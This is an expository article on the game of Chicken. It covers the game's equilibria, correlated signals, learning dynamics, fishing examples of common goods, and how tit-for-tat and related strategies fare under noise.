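# The Game of Chicken Between Artificial Agents: Competition and the Provision of a Common Good

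## How the game of Chicken works

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by holding out while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers steer towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face to one who keeps straight on, but if both keep straight on, they crash. Political scientists use the game to model nuclear brinkmanship. Biologists use a game with the same payoffs, called Hawk-Dove, to study contests over a resource. Researchers who study cooperation call it the Snowdrift game, in which two people need a job done and each hopes the other will do it. Researchers have also had artificial agents play Chicken, including short fixed programs, learning algorithms and language models, to see which agents yield and how often none of them does.

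### The payoffs

Each player has two actions. To yield is to swerve, to give up the prize or to do the shared work. To hold out is to drive straight on, to fight for the prize or to leave the work to the other. Four letters stand for what a player receives: T for holding out against a player who yields, R when both yield, S for yielding to a player who holds out, and P when both hold out, which is a clash. The game is Chicken whenever

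T > R > S > P.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann used an example with T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other yields | Other holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Hold out | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Swapping the last two payoffs turns Chicken into the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation, where T > R > P > S. With the numbers above, a player who yields to a hold-out would then get 0, and two hold-outs would get 2 each. Players would not need to guess each other's choice, because holding out would always give the higher payoff: 7 rather than 6 if the other yields, and 2 rather than 0 if the other holds out.

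In Chicken, a player's best move depends on what they expect the other player to do. If the other player yields, holding out earns 7 and yielding earns 6. If the other player holds out, yielding earns 2 and holding out earns 0. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and the difficulty is settling which of them will yield.

### The equilibria of a single round

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Chicken has two in which one player holds out and the other yields, for payoffs of 7 and 2. The hold-out would drop to 6 by yielding, and the yielder would drop to 0 by holding out. Nothing in the payoffs favours one of these equilibria over its mirror image, however, and two players who each expect to be the hold-out will clash. (A player who could visibly commit to holding out beforehand would settle the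 question in its own favour.)

In the third equilibrium, called the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random and holds out with probability 1/3. If the other player holds out with probability p, the expected payoff is 6(1 − p) + 2p, or 6 − 4p, for yielding and 7(1 − p) for holding out. These are equal when p = 1/3, so neither player can gain by changing its own probability. On average, both players hold out in one round of nine, both yield in four, and only one yields in the other four. Each player's average payoff is 4.67.

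For any payoffs of this kind, each player in the mixed equilibrium holds out with probability (T − R) / (T − R + S − P), where T − R is the gain from exploiting a player who yields and S − P is the extra loss from clashing instead of yielding. Making a clash worse therefore leads both players to hold out less often and leaves them better off in this equilibrium. If P falls from 0 to −2, for example, they hold out a fifth of the time, clash in one round of 25 and earn 5.2 each.

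If both players yield, each gets 6, which is more than the mixed equilibrium gives them. But mutual yielding is not an equilibrium of a single round, because a player who expects the other to yield can get 7 by holding out. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar temptation, but in Chicken holding out is better only if the other player yields.

### Shared signals

Players can do better than 4.67 with a signal. For example, a dealer could draw one of three cards with equal probability. One card has both players yield, one has the first player hold out and the second yield, and one has the reverse. The dealer tells each player only its own part.

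A player told to hold out knows that the other has been told to yield, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other has been told to yield or hold out, since two of the three cards include that instruction for it. Obeying pays (6 + 2)/2, or 4, on average, and holding out pays (7 + 0)/2, or 3.5. Both players therefore obey, provided each expects the other to. They never clash, and each earns an average of (7 + 2 + 6)/3, or 5. This is a correlated equilibrium, a plan in which players take their instructions from a shared signal and neither gains by disobeying.

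The device must tell each player only its own part, because a player who knew that both were to yield would hold out and take 7. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) retells Aumann's original version, in which the device has three equally likely outputs, A, B and C. One player learns only whether A came up, and the other learns only whether C did. A public coin toss that names the player who holds out is also a correlated equilibrium, but in the 7/6/2/0 game it gives each player an average payoff of only 4.5, because it rules out the rounds in which both yield as well as the clashes.

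A signal can bring about only so much mutual yielding. If the dealer assigned it too often, a player told to yield would do better by holding out, because the other player would probably be yielding too. In the 7/6/2/0 game the limit is half of all rounds, which gives each player 5.25. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this on people with a version of Chicken that paid 9, 7, 3 and 0. In one treatment the experimenters recommended mutual yielding 80% of the time. If the other subject obeyed, a subject who was advised to yield could expect 6.56 by yielding and 8 by holding out. Subjects typically followed recommendations only when these formed a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria. They were less willing to follow a set of recommendations that included some clashes and paid 4.8, even though it was also a correlated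 equilibrium. Subjects disobeyed some recommendations in every treatment.

A signal helps in Chicken because a player who expects the other to hold out would rather yield. No signal can help in this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where, as Aumann points out, a player gains by holding out whatever the signal is.

### Repetition

Repetition makes mutual yielding possible without a dealer, because each player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Suppose two agents yield as long as both have always yielded. If one holds out, the other holds out in every later round. The agent that held out first gains 1 in that round (7 instead of 6), but its best reply afterwards is to yield, which earns it 2 instead of 6, a loss of 4 in each later round. Holding out therefore brings no net gain if the chance of another round is always at least one in five.

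The threat is credible because the agent that carries it out earns 7 a round for as long as the offender gives way. But if the offender holds out as well, both receive 0 until one of them changes course. By contrast, two agents that punish each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma at least receive P, which is better than being exploited.

A known last round also undermines cooperation less in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players hold out in the last round whatever happened before, so neither can threaten to punish the other for holding out in the round before it. The same reasoning then rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Chicken has several equilibria for the last round, and players can let earlier play determine which one they follow. In a two-round game, both may yield in the first round and play the mixed equilibrium in the second, but a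 player who holds out in the first must yield in the second while the other holds out. Complying then brings an expected total of 6 + 4.67 = 10.67, more than the 7 + 2 = 9 from holding out first.

Agents in a repeated game may also take turns yielding, or the same one may yield every time. Taking turns averages 4.5 per round for each agent in the 7/6/2/0 game, less than the 6 from mutual yielding. It beats mutual yielding only when T + S is greater than 2R.

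### How simulated agents come to change

An equilibrium is a state in which agents can settle, but its definition does not specify how they reach it. In most simulations, the agents do not calculate an equilibrium. They start with some behaviour, and a rule changes it based on the payoff it earned.

The simplest such rule is selection by payoff. Replicator dynamics describes a large population in which each strategy grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average. Let x be the share of hold-outs in a population whose members meet at random. Holding out earns 7(1 − x) and yielding earns 6 − 4x, so the advantage of holding out is 1 − 3x, and the share changes at the rate

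x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

Agents in such a population do not need to reason or even change strategy, because more successful types leave more descendants. The resting points are still related to those of rational play. *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introductory text, notes that a stable steady state of the replicator dynamics is also a Nash equilibrium.

Copying can have the same effect within a single generation. If agents compare their earnings with those of a random other member and switch with a probability proportional to the shortfall, the population follows the replicator equation, but with cruder copying it does not. In Wolfram's *Expected Dynamics of an Intra-Population Imitation Model in the Two-Population Hawk-Dove Game*, an online simulation, an agent looks at one other member of its population and adopts that member's strategy whenever it earned more, however small the difference,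 and otherwise keeps its own. With the 7/6/2/0 payoffs, a single population under this rule would settle with half its members holding out rather than a third, because a hold-out that meets a yielder always earns more than any yielder. Clashes would then make up a quarter of all meetings instead of a ninth.

Reinforcement learning changes one agent's behaviour over time, as the agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn high rewards. In cross learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent shifts probability towards the action it just used, in proportion to the reward. An action therefore becomes more likely when its reward is above the agent's own average and less likely when it is below. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) includes a proof that two such learners follow the replicator equations as the step size goes to zero, a link that the survey *When Is a Game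 a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces to work by Börgers and Sarin in 1997. Q-learning, a more widely used method, keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and chooses actions with higher estimates more often. According to *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023), a variant of the replicator equation models its long-run behaviour, with an extra term for exploration that pulls the agent towards trying all its actions equally often.

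### One population or two

In a single population without roles, the replicator equation has one stable resting point, where one third of the members hold out. If a tenth hold out, hold-outs earn 6.3 and yielders 5.6, so holding out spreads. If six tenths hold out, hold-outs earn 2.8 and yielders 3.6, so holding out declines. Any starting mixture moves to this mixed equilibrium and stays there, with some members still clashing.

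Now suppose the agents are divided into two populations, with shares of hold-outs x and y, and each agent meets only members of the other population. Each population responds to its opponents' behaviour, so x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 3y) and y at the rate y(1 − y)(1 − 3x). One third in both is still a resting point, but it is no longer stable. If x is 0.34 and y is 0.32, for example, the first population faces opponents who hold out slightly less than a third of the time, so holding out does better than yielding and x rises. The second faces opponents who hold out slightly more than a third of the time, so yielding does better and y falls. Each change reinforces the other until the first population consists entirely of hold-outs and the second entirely of yielders. A small difference in the other direction would reverse the roles.

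In a laboratory experiment, people moved in the directions these equations predict. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) ran eight sessions, most with 12 students, who could switch actions at any moment during two-minute periods. The payoffs were 15, 9, 3 and 0, so two thirds of players hold out in the mixed equilibrium. For half of each session every student played against all the others, and for the other half only against the members of a second group. The experimenters never told the students which arrangement applied. Play came close to the mixed equilibrium in the single population. With two groups, it moved clearly towards one group holding out and the other yielding, even though this gave the first group five times as much as the second.

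Many populations fall between these cases because their agents meet their own group only some of the time. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*, joined the two cases with a single coupling parameter and found three regimes. Under the replicator equations for the 7/6/2/0 game, both groups stay at the mixed equilibrium when more than half of all meetings are within the agents' own group. When the proportion is between a third and a half, one group always yields and the other holds out at least two thirds of the time. Below a third, one group always yields and the other always holds out.

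Two individual learners behave like two populations, since each adjusts its own probabilities and faces only the other. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, simulated two learners that started out identical, each holding out with probability 0.1. Each learner kept a score for each action and added to it what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. At first the two moved together towards the mixed equilibrium. Then random play gave them slightly different scores, the difference grew, and one ended up always holding out while the other always yielded. Chance alone determined which one held out. Without randomness, two learners that started alike would have stayed alike. The split also depended on memory. These learners forgot nothing, but the model's equations imply that learners that discount old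 rounds quickly enough stay near the mixed equilibrium.

The agents therefore need something to distinguish them before they can form a convention, a rule about who yields that each follows because the others do. The difference does not have to affect the payoffs. It can be a label, the order of arrival or, as with the two learners, a run of luck. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) notes that the equations for separate populations also cover a single population whose members take both roles and can see which one they are in. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) considers a convention based on roles, in which an animal fights if it owns the territory and gives way if it is the intruder. The opposite rule would prevent clashes just as well. If agents take the two roles equally often,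 either rule also spreads the gains evenly, unlike a split between fixed groups.

A convention prevents clashes, but whether it raises the agents' average earnings depends on the payoffs. In the game that Oprea and colleagues used, a complete split, with one agent holding out and the other yielding in every round, would raise average earnings from 5 to 9. In the 7/6/2/0 game it would lower them slightly, from 4.67 to 4.5, because it would also eliminate the rounds in which both agents yield.

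## Two fishing problems with the same payoffs

The value of a convention depends on the payoffs, which depend on what the agents want. They may both want something that only one of them can have, or each may be waiting for the other to do a job that both need done. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a book chapter on the website of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives a fishing example of each. The two examples use different numbers, but the payoffs in both follow the order that defines Chicken.

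In the lobbying case, two small-scale fishermen each earn 10, and a fleet of foreign trawlers is about to move into their waters. The government will keep the trawlers out if at least one of the fishermen lobbies for protection. Lobbying costs 4 in total. If both fishermen lobby, they split the cost and keep 8 each. If only one does, he pays all 4 and keeps 6, while the other keeps 10. If neither does, the trawlers come and each man earns only 2.

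In the boats case, two fishermen each decide whether to send out one boat or two. If both send one, each earns 4. If one sends two and the other sends one, the first earns 6 and the second earns 1. If both send two, the catch per boat is so low that each loses 1.

| | Lobbying | Boats |
|---|---|---|
| T: hold out against a yielder | 10 | 6 |
| R: both yield | 8 | 4 |
| S: yield to a hold-out | 6 | 1 |
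| P: both hold out | 2 | −1 |

### What the fishermen can achieve

In the lobbying case, each man would prefer that the other lobby, but would rather lobby alone and get 6 than lose the waters and get 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each refuses to lobby with probability 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3, so nobody lobbies one time in nine, and each man's expected payoff is 7.33. They can do better by tossing a coin to decide who lobbies. Before the toss, each expects (10 + 6)/2, or 8, the same as if they shared the work. The man who loses the toss has no reason to back out, since his payoff would drop from 6 to 2.

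In the boats case, each man holds out half the time in the mixed equilibrium. They clash one time in four and earn an average of 2.5 each. A coin toss raises this to 3.5, still less than the 4 that each would earn with one boat. The three-card dealer described earlier would raise it to 3.67, and no other signal that treats the two men alike can do better.

The two men can average closer to 4 only if they meet repeatedly. FAO takes a plan from the game theorist Roger Myerson for a game whose length both players know. Each man puts out one boat until the last two rounds, when both play the mixed equilibrium. If one of them puts out a second boat before then, he must use one boat for the rest of the game while the other uses two. A man who cheats gains 2 (6 instead of 4) but loses 1.5 in each final round (1 instead of 2.5), so it takes two final rounds to deter him. The average payoff is 3.7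 over ten rounds and 3.97 over a hundred.

Repeating the game can also make the outcome worse. A player who expects many rounds may endure a long run of clashes to gain a reputation for toughness, hoping that someone else will give in and do the work. FAO points out that some equilibria of the repeated game are worse for both players than any equilibrium of a single round.

### Provision and appropriation

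Lobbying is a provision problem, in which people have to create a resource, maintain it or save it from destruction. FAO's other examples include repairing irrigation channels and guarding pastures against intruders. The boats pose an appropriation problem, in which the resource already exists and people have to decide how much each of them takes.

FAO argues that Chicken fits appropriation problems as well as provision problems, contrary to the common view, and gives lobster fishing as a further example. In some places there are more fishermen than good spots, and two who fish the same spot both lose money. Some communities give the spot to whoever gets there first. Others draw lots, which amounts to the coin toss from the lobbying case. Both rules are conventions of the kind described earlier.

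An agent yields by doing the work in a provision problem and by holding back in an appropriation problem. A fisherman who is too ill to lobby has held out, while one whose second boat breaks down has yielded. So an idle or faulty agent can cause a clash over shared work, but in a contest it leaves the prize to the other agent.

### Why the contest and the shared job are one game

The Hawk-Dove game and the Snowdrift game each describe Chicken with two numbers instead of four. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over a prize worth V. Two doves, which yield, get half each. A hawk, which holds out, takes the whole prize when it meets a dove, and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, they fight, and one wins V while the other loses C to injury, so each expects (V − C)/2. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* attributes these payoffs to the biologists John Maynard Smith and George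 Price, who proposed the game in 1973.

In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift blocking the road. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the snow costs c. If both shovel, each pays half. If one shovels, both get home but the shoveller pays the whole cost, and if neither does, both get nothing. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) argued in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that biologists had studied this game thoroughly as a model of animal conflict but neglected it as a model of cooperation.

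Subtracting b − c from every Snowdrift payoff turns one matrix into the other:

| | Snowdrift | Snowdrift less (b − c) | Hawk-Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | b | c | V |
| R | b − c/2 | c/2 | V/2 |
| S | b − c | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | c − b | (V − C)/2 |

The top three rows match if V = c. The bottom row then requires (c − C)/2 = c − b, which gives C = 2b − c. The conditions for Chicken also match, because C > V exactly when b > c.

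The prize in the contest is therefore the work avoided, c, which a driver wins by staying in the car while the other shovels. The cost of the fight is 2b − c, the two drivers' combined gain from a clear road, which they lose if both stay put.

The subtraction doesn't change the equilibria, because a player's choice depends only on the difference between what its two actions would earn, and taking the same amount off all four payoffs leaves every such difference unchanged. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) points out that the course of evolution under the replicator equation doesn't change either. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number changes only the speed of evolution.

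The lobbying case can serve as a check. Protection raises each man's income from 2 to 10, so b = 8, and c = 4. This gives V = 4 and C = 12. Subtracting 6 from each payoff (b − c, plus the 2 that each man earns in any case) leaves 4, 2, 0 and −4, which are the Hawk-Dove payoffs for those values. Together the two men earn 16 after lobbying costs if someone lobbies and 4 if nobody does, a difference of 12, which equals C. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the equilibrium share of hawks as the value of the prize divided by the cost of a fight, which here is 4/12, or 1/3 as before.

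In Snowdrift terms, this share is c/(2b − c). Simulation papers often call it r, the cost-to-benefit ratio, and use it as the game's only parameter, as in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025). When r is higher, the cost of the work is larger relative to its benefit, and more agents hold out in a population whose members meet at random.

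The boats case is a game of Chicken, but it fits neither the Hawk-Dove nor the Snowdrift matrix. Subtracting 1 from each payoff gives 5, 3, 0 and −2, but a Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 5 would pay 2.5, not 3, when both players yield. The 7/6/2/0 game fits neither matrix for the same reason. Every Snowdrift game is a Hawk-Dove game, but some games of Chicken are neither.

### When sharing the work becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

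A shared good produces Chicken only if the work is worth its cost to an agent who does it alone. Suppose that lobbying cost 12 instead of 4. A man who lobbied alone would end up with −2, so he would rather let the trawlers come and keep 2. If both lobbied, each would end up with 4. The payoffs would then be T = 10, R = 4, P = 2 and S = −2, which make a Prisoner's Dilemma. In general, Snowdrift becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when c lies between b and 2b. Hawk-Dove likewise becomes one when the prize is worth more than a fight costs.

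If lobbying cost more than 16, even two men sharing the cost would do better to leave the waters unprotected. Heckathorn (1996) calls this an altruist's dilemma, with T > P > R > S. An agent that "cooperates" still helps its partner, but if both cooperate, both are worse off than if neither had.

As the cost of lobbying rises, the outcomes of Chicken gradually approach those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With b = 8, each man in the mixed equilibrium holds out with probability 1/3 if lobbying costs 4, 3/5 if it costs 6 and 7/9 if it costs 7. At a cost of 7, nobody lobbies in 60% of cases, although either man would still gain by lobbying alone. Two agents can therefore fail to provide a good most of the time without being in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

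Chicken also requires that an agent would rather not contribute once another is doing so. This is always true in the Snowdrift game, because a second shoveller takes over half the work but adds nothing to the benefit. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) uses a more general model in which every contributor does the full amount of work and each further contribution may add less than the one before. In its example, a yeast cell secretes an enzyme that turns its surroundings into food, which neighbouring cells can also eat. The first batch of food may be vital to the cell that makes it, but further batches are worth less because a cell can eat only so much.

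Suppose that one cell's enzyme is worth 5 to each of two cells, that a second cell's enzyme adds 2.5 for each, and that producing the enzyme costs a cell 4. If its neighbour doesn't produce, a cell gains 1 by producing. If its neighbour does, the cell gets 5 by doing nothing and 3.5 by joining in, so the game is Chicken. At a cost of 6 it would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and at a cost of 2 each cell would do best to produce whatever the other did. If the second contribution were worth as much as the first, no cost would make the game Chicken.

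Hovi (1986) had already argued in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* that the right game depends on the good and on the group that would benefit from it. FAO shows that a growing group can turn Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma if its size makes the good more expensive to provide.

### Three outcomes that all count as cooperation

Researchers may call it cooperation when both agents yield, when they take turns yielding, or when the same one always yields. All three patterns avoid clashes, but they differ in the payoffs and in how these are divided between the agents.

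| | Lobbying | Boats | Choices that are yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 | all |
| They take turns | 8 and 8 | 3.5 and 3.5 | half |
| One always yields | 10 and 6 | 6 and 1 | half |
| Mixed equilibrium | 7.33 and 7.33 | 2.5 and 2.5 | two thirds in lobbying, half in boats |

Agents in the lobbying case and the two standard matrices can take turns at no loss, because their joint payoff when only one yields, T + S, equals their joint payoff when both yield, 2R. In the lobbying case both sums are 16. In Snowdrift both are 2b − c, because the snow takes the same amount of work whoever shovels it. In Hawk-Dove both are V, because the prize is worth the same whoever gets it.

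In the boats case, the two men earn 8 between them if both hold back, but 7 if one adds a second boat, because the boat earns its owner 2 more but reduces the other man's earnings by 3. When two workers get in each other's way, the pair can instead do better if only one works. For example, if two lobbyists duplicated some of each other's work and paid 3 each, they would have 14 between them, but 16 if only one went. They would then do better to take turns.

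Definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma often exclude games in which taking turns does as well as mutual cooperation. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, for instance, requires that 2R > S + T. The standard Snowdrift game does not meet this condition. If an experimenter counts only mutual yielding as success in that game, two agents that alternate perfectly will appear to fail in every round, even though they earn as much as two that always yield.

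The share of choices in which agents yield, a common measure of cooperation, can also mislead. In the boats case, it is one half for agents that take turns, for a pair in which one always yields, and for agents that choose at random and clash in a quarter of rounds. In the lobbying case, agents in the mixed equilibrium yield more often than agents that take turns but earn less, because sometimes both lobby and sometimes neither does. Counting clashes and recording each agent's payoff distinguishes these patterns.

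Mutual yielding lasts only if something deters both agents from holding out. The other two patterns need no such deterrent, because the agents play an equilibrium in every round. But agents that take turns must know whose turn it is, and how they might learn this is a separate problem.

FAO mistakenly says that the one-sided outcomes in the boats case are not Pareto-optimal, meaning that some other outcome would make one man better off and neither worse off. Moving from 6 and 1 to 4 and 4 raises the total but lowers the payoff of the man with two boats by 2, so he has no reason to agree. He might agree if he didn't yet know which man he would be, since 4 is more than the 3.5 he could expect from an even chance of 6 or 1.

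### Where the equivalence stops

The proof that the contest and the shared job are the same game covers only the two players' payoffs from a single meeting, but the outcome may also affect other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a man who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour from benefiting. Similarly, if other fishermen work the same waters, they gain when either man lobbies, whereas nobody outside a Hawk-Dove contest gets a share of the prize. Suppose 50 others would each gain 8. The two men would still both fail to lobby one time in nine, because their payoffs don't include the others' gains. Each failure would deprive the other fishermen of a combined 400 that the matrix leaves out, though it would benefit the trawler crews.

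The two stories also differ in whether an agent would want to meet another. A fisherman who has to lobby alone keeps 6. If a second fisherman is present, the first can still guarantee himself at least 6 by lobbying, and he expects 7.33 in the mixed equilibrium. An animal that finds a prize of 4 with no rival present keeps all of it, but with a rival it expects only 1.33 in the mixed equilibrium. The payoff matrices imply the same behavior once two agents meet, but agents that could choose whether to meet would seek partners in the Snowdrift game and avoid rivals in the Hawk-Dove game.

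Subtracting a constant can also matter when some agents play more often than others. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* describes Snowdrift simulations in which each agent loses a fixed amount, the participation cost, in every game it plays. The cost did not change how many agents yielded on a network where all agents had the same number of partners. On networks where some agents had many more partners than others, it removed the boost that such networks otherwise give to cooperation. When agents add up their earnings from all their games, an agent with twenty partners loses ten times as much to the participation cost as an agent with two.

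### Unequal players

The standard matrices also assume that the two players are alike. The economist Mancur Olson predicted that in an unequal group, the member with the most at stake would probably provide the good. FAO replies that a Chicken game between a rich and a poor player still has two one-sided equilibria, and in one of them the poor player provides the good alone.

In the mixed equilibrium, the fisherman with less at stake lobbies more often, contrary to Olson's prediction. If protection raised one fisherman's income by 16 instead of 8 and the other's payoffs stayed the same, the one with more at stake would still hold out a third of the time, but his partner would now hold out only a seventh of the time. If his partner held out more often than that, the fisherman with more at stake would have too much to lose by holding out and would always lobby. However, the earlier comparison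 of one population with two showed that agents that can tell their roles apart tend to move away from the mixed equilibrium, so a one-sided outcome is more likely.

Power can decide which man lobbies. If the richer man moves first and shows that he will not lobby, the poorer man's best reply is to lobby himself. The richer man knows this, so he refuses, and the poorer man provides the good even though he gains less from it. FAO stresses that the first move must be an unmistakable commitment. If the two men have roughly equal power, one man's signal may provoke a signal in return, and then neither has clearly moved first.

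Poverty can have the same effect without any show of power. FAO describes a rich and a poor farmer who share an irrigation canal that either could maintain alone. Maintaining it alone is plausible, since the yearly repairs on one system in Nepal take only four or five hours when all its members join in. The rich farmer has other assets, but the poor one would starve if the canal failed. He cannot accept even a small chance that the rich farmer will neglect it, so he does the repairs himself.

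In other cases extreme poverty protects a player from having to yield. In FAO's example, both players could use a resource sparingly, but one is too poor to be the only one who does. The poor player therefore does best by holding out, whatever the rich player does. The rich player knows this and yields, so the rich player gets 13 and the poor player gets 5. A player with no real choice can thus hold out as credibly as one who has deliberately committed to holding out.

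The rich player may then propose a rule under which a player who holds out while the other yields pays the other a fine of 3. The rule appears to bind both equally, and both yield if an outsider enforces it. But this raises the rich player's payoff from 13 to 15 and lowers the poor player's from 5 to 4, so the poor player would vote against the rule.

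## Tournaments of fixed strategies, with and without errors

The fine in the last example deters holding out because an outsider collects it. Without an outsider, agents have to punish each other, and they can do so only by holding out in turn. Tournaments are one way to compare rules for doing this. Researchers write or collect programs, each with a fixed rule for choosing its next move from the moves so far. Every program plays a long game against every other, and the program with the highest total score wins.

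The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known tournament of fixed strategies, which played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He asked game theorists to submit programs and had each pair play 200 rounds (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

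### Why retaliation costs more in Chicken

If an agent retaliates and its opponent holds out again, the retaliator gets S − P less in that round than it would by giving in, a loss of 2 in the 7/6/2/0 game. Swapping the last two payoffs turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the retaliator would gain 2 instead. A threat to retaliate is therefore harder to believe in Chicken. An opponent who expects the losses to make the retaliator give in can keep holding out until it does.

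Retaliation can still raise a strategy's total score if the opponent goes back to yielding. The retaliator then earns 6 a round instead of 2, so one round of mutual yielding makes up for the points lost in two clashes.

Tit-for-tat deters two kinds of exploitation. An opponent that always holds out earns 7 once and nothing afterwards, which is worse than 6 a round if the chance of another round is at least one in seven. An opponent could also hold out once and then yield while tit-for-tat punishes it, earning 7 and 2 instead of 6 and 6. Tit-for-tat deters this only if the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is one in four here. This second condition is stricter than the first in every game of Chicken, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium whenever it holds.

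However, the victim of a hold-out may have no reason to carry out the threat. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players holds out once. If the victim copies it, the two take turns holding out, and the victim earns 7, 2, 7, 2 and so on. If the victim yields instead, both go back to yielding and the victim earns 6 a round. Yielding is better whenever the chance of another round is more than one in four, which is when the threat matters. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

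A fixed program has no credibility problem because its strategy cannot change during the game. It retaliates even when doing so lowers its own payoff, and even when the other player defected by accident.

### What one error does

Noise is a small chance that a player's action is switched to its opposite. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are both yielding when noise turns one player's yield into a hold-out. In the next round, the other player copies the hold-out, while the first copies the other's earlier yield. They then keep alternating, and each averages a payoff of 4.5 a round instead of 6. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this alternation as a deadlock that the two have no real hope of escaping.

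Another error can end the alternation. If it turns the hold-out into a yield, both players return to yielding. If it turns the yield into a hold-out, both hold out and keep copying each other until a further error. Over a long game, all four combinations of moves occur equally often, so each player averages (7 + 6 + 2 + 0)/4, or 3.75. Rarer errors make each pattern last longer but don't change this average.

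The average is the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the last two payoffs swapped. In that game, two players at the single-round equilibrium always hold out and earn 2, so tit-for-tat does better even with noise. In Chicken, two players who ignore the past and play the mixed equilibrium earn 4.67, which is more than tit-for-tat earns with noise. They also clash in a ninth of rounds, while tit-for-tat players with noise clash in a quarter.

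A forgiving version of tit-for-tat sometimes yields after the other player has held out. If it does so a third of the time, an error leads on average to three rounds in which one player holds out and the other yields, before both yield again. But an opponent that expects forgiveness may hold out on purpose, and in a long 7/6/2/0 game this becomes profitable against a player that forgives more than three quarters of the time.

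Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned S or P. If one of two yielding players holds out by mistake, it earns 7 and holds out again, while the victim earns 2 and switches to holding out. They clash once, then both switch back to yielding. Unlike tit-for-tat, this rule gives both players a reason to go through with the punishment. A victim that accepts the clash earns 0 and then 6. If it yields again instead, it earns 2 and then 0, because the clash comes a round later. Clashing at once is better if the chance of another round is at least one in three.

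Contrite tit-for-tat avoids the clash. A player that holds out by mistake yields in the next round and does not strike back when the other player retaliates. Each player holds out once and yields once, and then both return to yielding. The rule works only if players know when they have held out by mistake.

The table compares these rules in the 7/6/2/0 game. The forgiving player forgives a third of the time. The 10% column gives the average payoff per round when two players follow the same rule, one action in ten is reversed, and both players know both the intended and the actual action. The last two columns give the average payoff without noise against a program that always holds out.

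| Rule | Each player's average loss from one error | With 10% noise | Against a constant hold-out | The same in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.5 a round until the next error | 3.75 | 0 | 2 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 4.5 | 5.22 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 7.5 | 4.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3 | 5.43 | 0 | 2 |

In Chicken, forgiveness raises a player's own payoff even against an opponent that doesn't deserve it, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it lowers that payoff. But leniency in Chicken also benefits the opponent. A strategy that always holds out earns nothing against tit-for-tat, 2.33 per round against forgiving tit-for-tat, and 3.5 against win-stay, lose-shift.

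### Generous and greedy programs

Carlsson and Jönsson (2002), in *Differences between the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game*, compared strategies in the two games under noise. As noise increased, forgiving strategies became increasingly successful in Chicken, while strategies that repeated their moves or took revenge did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), an article that discusses both games, quotes this finding. The payoffs are consistent with it, since noise gives programs more hold-outs to respond to, and retaliation lowers payoffs more in Chicken.

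The comparison grew out of earlier work on contests over a resource, including *An Iterated Hawk-and-Dove Game* (Carlsson and Johansson, 1997). The thesis *Game Theory and Agents* distinguishes such a game from the usual biological model, in which animals with fixed tendencies meet repeatedly. Agents in an iterated game know what happened in previous rounds and can respond to it. The thesis also describes a range of games from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken. Cooperative strategies had a greater advantage over defecting ones in games closer to Chicken.

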